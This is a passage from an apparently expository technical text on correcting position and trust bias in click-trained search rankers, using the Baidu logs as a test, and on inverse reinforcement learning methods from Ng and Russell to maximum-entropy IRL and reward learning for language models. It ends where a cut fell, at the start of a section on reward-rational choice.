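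Joachims and colleagues tried this on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, the engine swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21. The resulting propensities fell to about 0.12 at the lowest ranks. They then trained a weighted and an unweighted Ranking SVM on 21 days of clicks, about 7,200 in all, and compared rankings by interleaving:

| Weighted ranking against | Wins | Losses | Ties |
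|---|---|---|---|
| The engine's hand-tuned ranking | 87 | 48 | 83 |
| The unweighted ranking | 95 | 60 | 102 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The second comparison is the better test of weighting, since both rankers learned from the same clicks. It is good evidence that even a simple model of position bias can help, although it comes from one specialised search engine.

Engines that can experiment all the time have another option that doesn't require a click model. *To Model or to Intervene* (Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2019) describes an online method that partly randomises every ranking and weights skip-based preferences to remove their skew. Suppose the engine shows page A above page B in 90% of searches and B above A in 10%. A preference for B inferred from the common order gets a weight of 0.1, and a preference for A inferred from the rare order gets a weight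 of 0.9. If users like the pages equally, the two kinds of evidence cancel.

Jagerman and colleagues compared this approach with propensity weighting under different amounts of bias and noise. Propensity weighting produced better rankings when bias and noise were low, but the online method did better when they were high. Under heavy noise, propensity weighting could make the results worse for users. A ranker trained on old logs can therefore do harm once the engine starts using it, even though learning from logs is often considered safe because it spares users from experiments.

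### Why trust bias needs a different correction

The swap experiment assumes that every lost click is due to people not looking, but trust bias also adds mistaken clicks near the top. The error rate then differs between ranks, so the proof about random mistakes no longer applies.

Vardasbi and colleagues start from an earlier model of trust bias by Aman Agarwal and colleagues. Let θₖ be the chance that a user examines rank k. Having examined a result there, the user clicks with probability εₖ⁺ if it is relevant and εₖ⁻ if it isn't. If γ is the chance that the result is relevant, then

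P(click) = θₖ · (εₖ⁺ · γ + εₖ⁻ · (1 − γ)) = αₖ · γ + βₖ,

where αₖ = θₖ(εₖ⁺ − εₖ⁻) and βₖ = θₖεₖ⁻. Clicks now depend on relevance through a multiplication and an addition, which mathematicians call an affine transformation. Dividing by a propensity can undo only the multiplication.

In the example of pages A and B, suppose that people at rank 1 always click a relevant result but also click an irrelevant one 40% of the time, while at rank 3 they never click an irrelevant one. A now gets 0.6 × 300 + 400 = 580 clicks in 1,000 searches. B still has a weighted count of 500, so propensity weighting wrongly puts A first again. Multiplying A's clicks by 0.52 would bring them down to the correct 300, but the same weight would credit a completely irrelevant page at rank 1 with about 207, because 400 people click it by mistake. No single weight for rank 1 is right for every page, and the learner can't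 choose a weight for each page without already knowing its relevance.

The affine correction subtracts βₖ before dividing by αₖ. For A this gives (0.58 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.3, the correct relevance. The subtraction applies every time the engine shows a page, even when nobody clicks it. At rank 1, a click adds (1 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 1 to A's score, and a display without a click subtracts 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. A page at rank 1 therefore has a positive average score only if users click it more often than they would from trust alone. If there is no trust bias, βₖ is zero and the method reduces to propensity weighting.

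Vardasbi and his co-authors proved that their correction removes both biases when the model is right. In experiments with simulated clicks, it came closer than earlier methods to the best possible ranking. Real engines would have to estimate α and β as well, from logs that don't record which clicks were mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier used a weighting that is biased, according to the proof, but it still significantly improved searches of email and other personal documents, so an imperfect correction may be worth using.

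### The test on Baidu's logs

Most of the evidence for these methods came from simulations, in which researchers generated the clicks from a model much like the one they later used to correct them. In 2022 Lixin Zou and colleagues released logs of over 1.2 billion search sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu, along with expert relevance judgements for about 7,000 queries. They tested four corrections on this data and found that none was clearly better overall than using the clicks uncorrected.

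Hager and colleagues suspected a problem with the original tests because a random ordering scored higher than every method. The data also included many placeholder entries, and one method used a position bias copied from a software library instead of one estimated from Baidu's users. They cleaned the data, estimated the position bias and repeated the comparison on subsets of the log.

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) scores a ranking by adding up the experts' grades, with more weight on results near the top. The table shows DCG for the first ten results, and higher scores are better. In the first two rows, a small network learned from text features that a language model had already produced. In the last two, the language model itself learned from the clicks.

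| What learned from the clicks | No correction | Propensity weighting | Best other correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, one result at a time | 7.55 | 7.44 | 7.66 |
| Small network, whole lists | 7.84 | 7.89 | 7.89 |
| Language model, one result at a time | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
| Language model, whole lists | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

A random order scored 6.69. The corrections made little difference to the small networks. They sometimes made a large difference to the language models, but often for the worse, and the best ranker in the table used no correction. Whether a ranker learned from single results or whole lists mattered more than the corrections did.

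All of them ranked pages worse than BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores a page by how well its words match the query. BM25 uses no clicks, and the researchers didn't tune it, yet it scored 9.54. Some of the small networks received the BM25 score as an input, but after training on clicks their best score was 7.81.

The corrections did consistently improve predictions of which results users would click, but this is weaker support for them than it may seem. Only the corrected models took account of position when predicting clicks, so they could predict clicks better without estimating the pages' relevance any better.

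Hager and his co-authors consider several explanations:

- Baidu's users may have no position bias to correct. This is unlikely, since four ways of estimating it gave similar results and all found a strong bias towards the top.
- Users may behave in more complicated ways than the position-based model allows. But in earlier simulations, corrections based on that model still helped somewhat when users behaved differently.
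- The training and test data differ. The rankers learned from results in Baidu's top ten, while the experts also graded pages from much further down. Only 12.7% of the experts' queries appeared in the training data.
- Baidu's existing ranking may already be so good that its clicks have little to add.
- Users and experts may disagree about what is relevant.

The last explanation is a reason to doubt the test itself. An expert judging a page for the query "jaguar" can't see who is searching and has to guess how many people want the animal, while each user knows what they want. Joachims and his co-authors had already given this as a reason to prefer clicks to expert labels. But users click before reading the page, so a tempting title can attract clicks to a page that an expert would rightly reject. Low agreement with experts therefore doesn't show that the corrections failed to serve Baidu's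 users. Interleaving the corrected and uncorrected rankings for live users would be a more direct test, but researchers who have only the log can't run it.

### Satisfied users and unclicked results

One response has been to add factors that the position-based model leaves out. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, point out that people often stop clicking once they have what they need. In Baidu sessions with at least one click, about two-thirds had exactly one, about a third had two, and only 1.2% had more. If a list contains five good results, most will go unclicked even when the user has seen them, and a learner may treat them as bad.

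Yu and colleagues therefore add a third factor to the model, the chance that the list as a whole gets a click, and divide by this as well. The extra weight is the same for every result in a list, so it can't change the order of results within one search, but it reduces the influence of searches that probably contain many good results without clicks.

On a subset of the Baidu data, they measured normalised DCG, which divides each query's DCG by the highest possible for that query. Their method scored 0.502 for the first ten results, against 0.495 for uncorrected clicks and 0.493 for ordinary propensity weighting. The query-level weights alone scored 0.499. The improvement is statistically significant but small, and the results confirm that correcting for position alone achieves little on this data.

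The uncorrected ranker beat BM25 in this test, 0.495 to 0.477, reversing the earlier result. But its inputs included BM25 and the score of a language model that another team had built for a competition on Baidu's data. The ranker therefore had much better information about each page to start with, so its lead over BM25 doesn't show that the clicks were responsible.

### Telling position from relevance

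Many companies use a two-tower model, which learns position bias and relevance from the same clicks. One part, or tower, gives each rank a score, and the other gives each page a score based on its features. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum into a click probability. The search engine ranks pages using only the page score.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, asked when clicks are enough to separate the scores. Suppose page A always appears at rank 1 and has a total score of 0, so half of users click it. Page B always appears at rank 2 and has a total score of −1, so 27% of users click it. If both ranks have the same position score, A is the better page by 1. If rank 1 has an advantage of 2, B is better by 1. Both explanations fit the clicks perfectly, and more searches with the pages in the same order won't distinguish them.

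Swapping the pages can reveal the advantage of rank 1. If B's total rises to 1 at rank 1, meaning 73% of users click it, that advantage must be 2. The engine doesn't have to try every page at every rank, as long as shared pages connect all the ranks. For example, one page might appear at ranks 1 and 2 and another at ranks 2 and 3. Without swaps, the engine can compare similar pages at different ranks, provided the model gives similar pages similar scores. But the more features a model uses, the fewer pages count as similar.

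Earlier studies had found that two-tower models performed worse when trained on clicks from better search engines. Hager and colleagues proved that the existing ranking does no harm if the model describes users correctly and the clicks can separate the two scores. If the model is wrong, its errors may correlate with the positions the engine gives pages. For example, if the engine promotes pages for a reason missing from the model's inputs, the model will attribute their extra clicks to position.

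In simulations where the engine used all 136 features but the model had only 100 of them, the estimates of position bias were wrong, and the error grew as the engine's rankings became less random. Weighting each page by how rarely it appeared at its rank removed most of this extra error, but only if the engine sometimes varied the order.

This weakens one argument from the Baidu study. Four methods had agreed about the position bias, which suggested that the clicks could be used to separate the effect of position from that of relevance. But as the 2024 paper acknowledges, Baidu probably moved pages between ranks for reasons the data didn't record. The four methods may therefore share an error.

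### Why a rational user stops looking

All these methods treat the effect of position as a distortion to remove. Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, treats it as the result of a sensible decision. In this model, the user knows that the engine puts better results first but sometimes gets the order wrong. Inspecting a result takes some effort and reveals its relevance. At any point the user can stop and take the best result found so far or an outside option, such as asking a friend.

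The user also doesn't know beforehand how good the page of results is. Each inspection therefore reveals one result and provides a clue about the rest. Ma proves that the user can do no better than to read from the top, and should stop after t results when

Mₜ − mₜ ≥ aₜ₊₁ + κₜ.

Mₜ is the value of the best option so far and mₜ is the user's current estimate of the average result on the page. aₜ₊₁ is how much better or worse than average a result at the next rank tends to be. κₜ is a margin that depends on the effort of looking and on how much the user still has to learn.

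In one of Ma's illustrations, the user expects an average result to be worth 0, has an outside option worth −0.5 and loses 0.15 for each inspection. Under a simplified version of the rule that looks only one step ahead, this user goes on to the second result if the first is worth between about −2.8 and 1.8. Above 1.8, the next result is unlikely to be better by enough to justify the effort. Below −2.8, the first result is so bad that the user expects the rest of the page to be poor too, and gives up. In the cascade model and its successors, by contrast, a worse result never makes the user more likely to stop.

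A user may therefore inspect only the first result for at least three reasons. The result may have been so good that they chose it, or so bad that they gave up searching. Or they may have trusted the engine enough to stop there regardless of the result's quality. If inspecting a result means opening it, all three leave the same single click in the log, so counting such clicks as successes would confuse engagement with value. A later purchase or booking would help distinguish the three cases, but a general search engine seldom records one.

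The model also implies that a search engine's ranking can become so reliable that the engine can no longer learn from its users. As the ranking becomes more reliable, people have more reason to stop at the first result, and Ma proves that beyond a certain level of reliability they always do. The log then has no evidence about lower results, even though some of them are still better than the first. This would make an already strong ranking harder to improve, which was one of the suggested explanations for the Baidu results.

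Ma used the stopping rule to learn relevance from how far people read. If someone reaches the fourth result, the first three were probably neither good enough nor bad enough to end the search. The method fits relevance scores that make the observed stopping points likely, without using clicks. A ranker trained this way on 1.4 million Baidu sessions had a DCG of 9.10 for the first ten results. A ranker trained on clicks from the same sessions with the same features scored 7.60, and the best click-trained ranker in the 2024 study scored 8.48.

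How far people read evidently contains information that these click-trained rankers missed. It is less clear that people stop for the reasons in Ma's model. The test counted a result as inspected if it appeared on the user's screen, but a phone can show about three results at once, and people may not read them all. The comparison on matched data also used a simple click-trained ranker that treated every unclicked result as bad.

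BM25 still did better, at 9.54. Ma replies that this shows only that BM25 is closer to the experts' judgements, which may differ from what users wanted. But Ma's lead over the click-trained rankers is measured against the same judgements.

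## Inferring rewards from demonstrations

A click is one choice from a short list. When someone drives to work or walks across a room, each action changes what they can do next, so a single demonstration contains a chain of connected choices. A learner can copy the behaviour, which researchers call behaviour cloning, or it can infer the reward function behind the behaviour and then plan its own actions. Researchers call the second approach inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour.

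Suppose a person walks from the door of a room to a desk. The direct path takes 2 steps and crosses a carpet, but the person takes 4 steps on the tiles around it. Perhaps they want to keep the carpet clean. Let each step cost 1 and crossing the carpet cost w:

reward = −(steps) − w · (carpet crossings).

The tile path scores −4 and the carpet path −2 − w. Under the softmax rule with β = 1,

P(tiles) = exp(−4) / (exp(−4) + exp(−2 − w)) = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − w)).

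The probability of taking the tiles is 0.12 at w = 0 and 0.73 at w = 3, so one walk on the tiles is fairly good evidence that the person cares about the carpet. But it sets no upper limit on how much they care. The probability keeps rising towards 1 as w grows, so w = 30 fits better than w = 3. Walks on which the person doesn't take the tiles are what limit the estimate. If they take the tiles on 8 walks out of 10, the best-fitting w is about 3.4, where the probability is 0.8.

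### When the reward generalises better

A program that copies these ten walks learns to take the tiles 80% of the time. If someone then moves a bookcase so that the tiled path around the carpet takes 7 steps, the copying program still takes it 80% of the time. A program that learned w = 3.4 weighs the 5 extra steps against a carpet penalty of 3.4 and predicts that the person will take the tiles only 17% of the time.

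Learning the reward function works better here because the room changed but the person's wants did not. If the person had bought a cheaper carpet instead, w would be out of date too. But to infer the reward, the program has to know where each path leads and how long it is, while a copying program needs only a record of what the person did in each place. With plenty of demonstrations and a room that never changes, copying may be good enough.

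Long tasks are harder to copy, even in familiar surroundings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the standard result for a program that copies an expert with an error rate of ε in the situations the expert met. One error can take the program somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples and is likely to err again. Over T steps, the bound on its expected errors grows with T²ε. If the program could train on the situations it reaches itself, with the expert showing what to do there, the bound would grow only with Tε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the bounds are 10 errors and 0.1 errors, ignoring constant factors. A program with a reward function and a model of its surroundings can plan its way out of an unfamiliar situation without asking the expert again.

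### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

The problem goes back to the early days of optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system so as to minimize a cost function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function from the optimal way to control a system. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the problem in reinforcement learning, starting with an expert who never makes mistakes.

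In the carpet room, a perfect chooser takes the tiles only if −4 ≥ −2 − w, which means w ≥ 2. Ng and Russell derived inequalities of this kind for any problem with a finite number of states. Rename the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is action 1. Let R list the reward of each state, and let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action 1. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

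V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. Action 1 is optimal if no other action a leads on average to better states, so P₁V must be at least PₐV in every state. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this step in a few lines. Substituting for V gives

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Everything here except R is known, so these are linear inequalities in the rewards, and linear programming can find solutions efficiently.

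Too many reward functions can explain the expert's behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences, described in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. They favoured rewards that make the expert's action much better than the next best one, within a limit on the size of any reward. They also subtracted a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards, which tends to leave most states with a reward of zero.

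In the carpet room, with the cost of a step fixed at 1, the gap is w − 2. Maximising it pushes w up to whatever limit the analyst has set. With the penalty, w still goes to the limit if λ is below 1, but drops to 2 if λ is above 1. The walk shows only that w is at least 2, and the analyst's choice of limit and λ determines which value the method returns. The method also handles lapses poorly. If the person takes the tiles eight times and the carpet twice, the only w that makes both paths optimal is 2, which would mean the person doesn't care which way they go.

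### Matching what the expert achieves

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on finding the true reward function and looked for a policy that performs as well as the expert's. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Write θ for the list of weights and μ(π) for the discounted total of each feature that a policy π collects on average. Then

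value of π = θ · μ(π).

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same expected feature totals have the same value, whatever the weights are. If the totals differ by a distance of at most ε and the weight vector has length at most 1, the policies' values differ by at most ε.

The person in the carpet room averages 3.6 steps and 0.2 carpet crossings per walk. A robot that randomly chooses the tiles 80% of the time has the same averages, so it does as well as the person whether w is 0 or 300. However, the robot has learned nothing about w, and it is no longer guaranteed to do as well as the person once the bookcase moves.

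In larger problems, matching these totals is much easier than matching every action, and the learner does it by repeated guessing:

1. Start with any policy and work out which features it collects.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is small enough, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

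Finding the weights is a maximum-margin problem, which support vector machine software can solve. At the end, someone can pick a policy from the collection by hand, or the program can mix several at random to match the expert's totals. Abbeel and Ng proved that the numbers of rounds and demonstrations sufficient for a given accuracy grow little faster than the number of features. Neither bound depends on the number of states.

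An experiment compared inferring the expert's rewards with copying the expert's actions on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried rewards. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the learner in a random direction. One copying program repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one and otherwise acted at random. Others learned a single rule for each region, which was too crude to match the expert's performance. The program that inferred rewards came close to the expert after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying programs needed.

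The test suited the reward learner, which knew how the grid worked and had 64 features that could express the true reward exactly. The copying programs had no use for knowledge of the grid, and they lacked features that matched the reward so well. So the experiment shows how much a learner can gain when the rewards are simple and it already knows how its environment works, but it doesn't show that most tasks are like this.

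In a second experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car on a motorway for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them dangerous. The program reproduced every style. Two of the demonstrations had the same collision rate, 6%. In one, the driver stayed off the road on the right and came back to hit cars in the right lane, while in the other he kept to the middle lane and ignored the traffic. The learned weight on collisions was 0.108 for the first demonstration and 0.009 for the second, which fits the idea that the driver was trying to crash only in the first. However, Abbeel and Ng's theory guarantees nothing about the weights, and they picked the policy for each style by inspection.

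### A probability for every reward function

If many reward functions fit the evidence, a learner can keep them all and give each a probability. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled each action as a noisy choice:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α · Q*(s, a, R)).

Q* is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and α has the same role as β. Multiplying these probabilities over all the observed actions gives the likelihood of the demonstration. Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with a prior, the learner's belief about rewards before seeing the demonstration.

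Suppose the learner initially believes that the carpet cost w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. After one walk on the tiles, the probability that w is below 2 falls from 20% to 7%, but the average estimate rises only from 5 to 5.9. With a prior from 0 to 20, the average would have risen from 10 to 11. After one demonstration, then, the estimate still depends almost entirely on the prior. After ten walks, eight of them on the tiles, both priors give an average of about 3.6, with a 95% chance that w is between 2.1 and 5.5.

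Ramachandran and Amir suggest choosing the prior to suit the problem. A prior with a peak at zero works when most states probably have negligible rewards. In an adventure game, where neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards, the prior can link those rewards. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that if the expert is always right and its policy is fully known, Ng and Russell's method amounts to picking the most probable reward function under one such peaked prior. The method's penalty on large rewards therefore acts as an assumption that rewards are usually small.

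A program that has to act while uncertain about the reward function can plan for the average reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved that no other policy does better on average across the posterior. In the rearranged room, the program would cross the carpet, because the average carpet penalty of 3.6 is smaller than the penalty for 5 extra steps. This assumes that the program can't ask questions or watch more demonstrations before it acts.

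They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of imperfect expert. One hadn't finished learning the task, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's method, and led to better policies. A method that assumes a perfect expert was likely to do poorly with these ones, so the result supports allowing for mistakes more than it supports this particular model of them.

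### Whole paths as choices

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went back to matching features. Usually many different mixtures of paths match the same averages, and Abbeel and Ng had no principle for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues chose the mixture with the greatest entropy, the one that adds no preferences beyond those the averages require. The same argument leads to softmax for a single choice, and here it leads to softmax over whole paths:

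P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ).

The list f(path) contains the total of each feature along the path, and the normalising constant Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over every possible path. The weights θ absorb β. Jeon and colleagues later treated this model as the case of reward-rational choice in which the options are all the trajectories the person could have taken.

The learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable. For m demonstrations, it maximises the log-likelihood

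L(θ) = Σᵢ θ · f(pathᵢ) − m · log Z(θ).

The gradient shows how to change the weights to improve the fit. Divided by m, it is

(average features of the demonstrated paths) − (average features the model predicts).

In the carpet room, the person crosses the carpet on 20% of walks. At w = 0, the model predicts 88%, so w has to rise. At w = 3, it predicts 27%, still slightly too high. At about w = 3.4, the prediction matches and the learner stops. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the likelihood has no lower peaks where the learner could get stuck. At the maximum, the model's average features match the person's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also holds.

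Ziebart and colleagues contrast this with models that apply softmax to each action, such as Ramachandran and Amir's. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. The first two share a road out of A and divide later, while the third leaves by another road. An action-by-action model splits drivers evenly at A, so the third route gets 50% of them and the other two get 25% each. The percentages can differ on the way back from B. The model of whole paths gives each route a third in both directions.

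Equal shares seem right for three distinct routes. But if the first two differ by only one block, they resemble the repainted buses, and a half-and-half split at A may describe drivers better. The path model also needs an approximation when actions have uncertain outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues assume that the uncertainty has little effect on people's behavior, which suits driving better than card games.

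### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tried their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible transitions between them. The researchers described each path by 22 features, such as the number of miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

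For each test trip, a model predicted the driver's route from the start and destination. The table shows how much of the route the predictions matched, and how often a prediction matched at least 90% of the distance.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax over actions, most likely path | 77.3% | 50.4% |
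| Softmax over actions, lowest-cost path | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Softmax over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The path model's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. It also typically gave the drivers' actual routes almost three times as much probability as the action model did. But the action model's learned costs achieved more than four-fifths of the path model's gain in distance matched over the fastest route, so learning what the drivers avoided mattered more than the choice between the two kinds of softmax.

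It is less clear whether the learned penalties match the drivers' preferences. The model added a 1.4-second penalty for every road segment, however short, which discouraged routes made up of many small roads. Drivers may dislike such routes, or the penalty may reflect the effect of traffic lights and stop signs, which were not among the features. The test can't separate these explanations because the test trips came from the same drivers in the same city. McFadden's railway forecast raised the same problem. A test in another city would have been more informative, because that is where a reward function should predict better than a record of habits.

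### The cost of the normalising sum

Z has only two terms in the carpet room. In Pittsburgh, each road segment led on average to three others, so a trip through 50 junctions could in principle follow any of 3⁵⁰ paths, or about 7 × 10²³. No computer can list them all to calculate Z, which also changes every time the learner adjusts the weights.

Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every path by using the fact that paths that meet at the same place have the same possible continuations. Their algorithm works backwards from the destination and stores one number for each segment, the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways of finishing the trip from there. When the outcome of every turn is certain, that number is exp(the segment's own reward) times the total of the numbers for the segments it leads to. Each onward segment's share of that total is the probability that the driver turns onto it. A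 second pass, forwards from the start, uses these probabilities to calculate how often the model expects a driver to use each segment, which is all the gradient requires. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the trip instead of exponentially. For the taxi data, they saved more time by considering a smaller set of reasonably good paths.

Ramachandran and Amir's method also involves a sum over all reward functions. Their program samples reward functions by making small random changes and accepting or rejecting each one according to how probable the new function is relative to the old. The sum is the same for both functions, so it cancels in the ratio. The program still has to find the best policy for each reward function it tries, but it saves time by starting from the previous policy, which usually needs little change.

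A softmax over actions has a separate denominator in each state, which doesn't cancel because it depends on the rewards. Without it, a walk on the tiles would be equally probable at every w, since that walk earns −4 whatever the penalty for carpet. Computing the denominator takes little compute when a state has only a few actions, but Ramachandran and Amir omit it from their proof that their sampler works quickly.

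Neither shortcut works when the learner can't list the states, as with a robot arm that moves continuously or a program that writes text. The learner can instead estimate Z from a random sample of trajectories by averaging exp(reward) / q, where q is the probability of drawing each trajectory. This is the same correction as dividing a click by its propensity, and it has the same weakness. If the sample rarely includes high-reward trajectories, most estimates of Z will be too low and a few will be far too high. Another solution, now common with language models, avoids calculating Z by training a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's.

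### Why the reward stays ambiguous

The reward would remain ambiguous even if softmax described the person perfectly and the learner had watched long enough to know the exact probability of every action. Errors in the assumed model of behaviour cause separate problems.

Noisy choices remove some of the ambiguity. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a perfect chooser does, but under softmax it implies that the person takes each path half the time, which doesn't fit a split of 80% and 20%. Multiplying every reward by ten also leaves a perfect chooser's behavior unchanged, but under softmax it changes the probabilities unless β is divided by ten.

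Another kind of ambiguity survives the noise. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, considered what happens when each state has a potential Φ, which can be any number, and the reward for moving from state s to state s′ changes to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ is 1, and the tiles have a potential of 5 while everywhere else has 0. Stepping onto the tiles now adds 5 to the reward, and stepping off them subtracts 5. A walk to the desk over the tiles gains and loses the same amount, so its total is still −4. We cannot tell from any record of these walks whether someone enjoys reaching the tiles and equally regrets leaving them, or feels neither. Ng and his co-authors proved that this change, called potential shaping, never alters which policy is optimal. Apart from rescaling, it is the only kind of change guaranteed to preserve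 the optimal policy in every environment.

When the learner has seen only one environment, there is still more freedom. Cao and colleagues worked out every reward function that fits a given softmax policy π. Let λ be 1/β and let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from s to s′. For any function v whatever, the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the observed behaviour, where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The function v gives the long-run value of being in each state, which behaviour alone doesn't reveal. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward function has 400 numbers. The policy settles 300 of them and leaves 100 free.

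The simplest case is v = 0, where the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. If the tiles are to the left of the door, this reward function describes someone who likes turning left. It fits the ten walks perfectly but doesn't depend on carpets. In the rearranged room, a program using it would go left 80% of the time, as it would if it had simply copied the person's actions. So inferring a reward isn't automatically better than copying. The program that learned w = 3.4 generalised because someone had told it that steps and carpets mattered.

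### What a second environment adds

That program also fixed the penalty for each step at 1. If the step penalty is instead an unknown c, we can infer from eight tile walks out of ten only that w − 2c is about 1.4. A carpet penalty of 1.4 with no step penalty fits as well as 3.4 with a step penalty of 1, or 5.4 with a step penalty of 2.

Watching the same person in the rearranged room, where the detour takes 5 extra steps, gives us a second equation. If they take the tiles 17% of the time there, w − 5c is about −1.6. Up to rounding, the only solution to both equations is c = 1 and w = 3.4.

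Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a learner observes softmax behaviour under the same reward function in two environments that differ enough, it can recover the reward function up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. Observing two people who share a reward function but discount the future at different rates can also make this possible. If no reward function fits both sets of behaviour, either the person wanted different things in the two settings or the model of their behaviour is wrong. Observing a single environment would not have revealed this problem.

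The theorem assumes that the learner knows β, the discount rates, how both environments work and the exact probability of every action. Real records give only estimates of these probabilities. When the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimates cause large errors in the inferred reward. If the detour had grown from 4 steps to 5 instead of 7, the same error in the observed frequencies would have had three times the effect on c.

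Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward function will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues these ambiguities and compares how much each kind of data leaves with how much each application can tolerate. A planner for the same room can use any reward function that fits the demonstrations. A planner for a new room, or a psychologist who wants to know how much someone cares about a carpet, needs more evidence or stronger assumptions.

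### Rewards from expert-written text

Language models learn largely from demonstrations, since people wrote most of the text they train on. Sun and van der Schaar describe writing as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and each action adds the next token, a word or part of a word. The result of each action is certain, because the token just joins the end of the text. But the reward for a good answer is missing, and nobody can write it down.

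Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train a language model on expert answers, is behaviour cloning. It raises the probability of each token the expert wrote, given the tokens before it. As with all behaviour cloning, the model learns to continue the expert's partial answers but in use has to continue its own. But a language model can generate as many trial answers as its developers have the compute for, so a learned reward could guide it in the situations it reaches itself.

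To get such a reward, Sun and van der Schaar describe training a classifier on a mixture of expert answers and the model's own. If D is the probability it gives that an answer came from the expert, the reward is

r = log D − log(1 − D).

An answer with D = 0.9 gets a reward of 2.2, one with D = 0.5 gets 0, and one with D = 0.1 gets −2.2. The model learns to write answers with higher rewards, the classifier is retrained on the new answers, and these two steps repeat.

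Both methods try to bring the model's answers closer to the expert's, but they penalise different errors. Fine-tuning heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to anything the expert wrote, while the classifier method penalises it for writing what the expert would not. If half of the expert answers are formal and half are chatty, a model that can't learn both styles well will tend to spread its answers across both under fine-tuning, but settle on one under the classifier method.

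The classifier's reward is also weaker evidence than the carpet cost. The person in the room could have taken either path, but the expert never saw the model's answers, so the expert's preference for their own answer is assumed rather than observed. The reward also depends on the current model. If the model eventually writes exactly as the expert does, even an ideal classifier can only guess, and every answer earns 0. A classifier can also tell the expert's answers from the model's by length or turns of phrase that have nothing to do with quality.

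Even so, such a classifier can pick good answers from a batch of candidates, a method known as best-of-N sampling. Sun and van der Schaar showed this in earlier work, according to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025). That paper applies the idea to reasoning questions, where developers often have expert answers but no automatic way to check new ones. One model reasons before answering, and a critic, which also reasons first, tries to distinguish that answer from the expert's. Both improve together through reinforcement learning.

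*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents R-AIRL, a method that learns a reward by comparing an expert's written reasoning with the model's. The reward can apply to the whole argument, to stretches of it or to each small step. Scoring the parts is useful because a single score for a long argument doesn't show where it went wrong. Developers can use the learned reward to train the model, rank its answers or locate mistakes, and nobody has to label the steps as right or wrong.

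Better answers after such training would not prove that the reward captured what makes the expert's reasoning good. Sun and van der Schaar cite studies in which even spurious or minimal rewards significantly improved language models' results in mathematics, apparently because training led them to format their answers more effectively. A fair test would train one copy of the model on the inferred reward and another on a meaningless one, then compare them on problems unlike those the expert answered.

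## The reward-rational choice formalism

A click on a search result and a walk around a carpet are both evidence of what someone wants because the person could have done something else. Jeon and colleagues built a general formalism on this idea, which treats human behaviour as an approximately rational choice among options, even when nobody presented the person with any. To interpret a new kind of behaviour, a researcher has to work out what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant for the robot.

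### Options, grounding and choice

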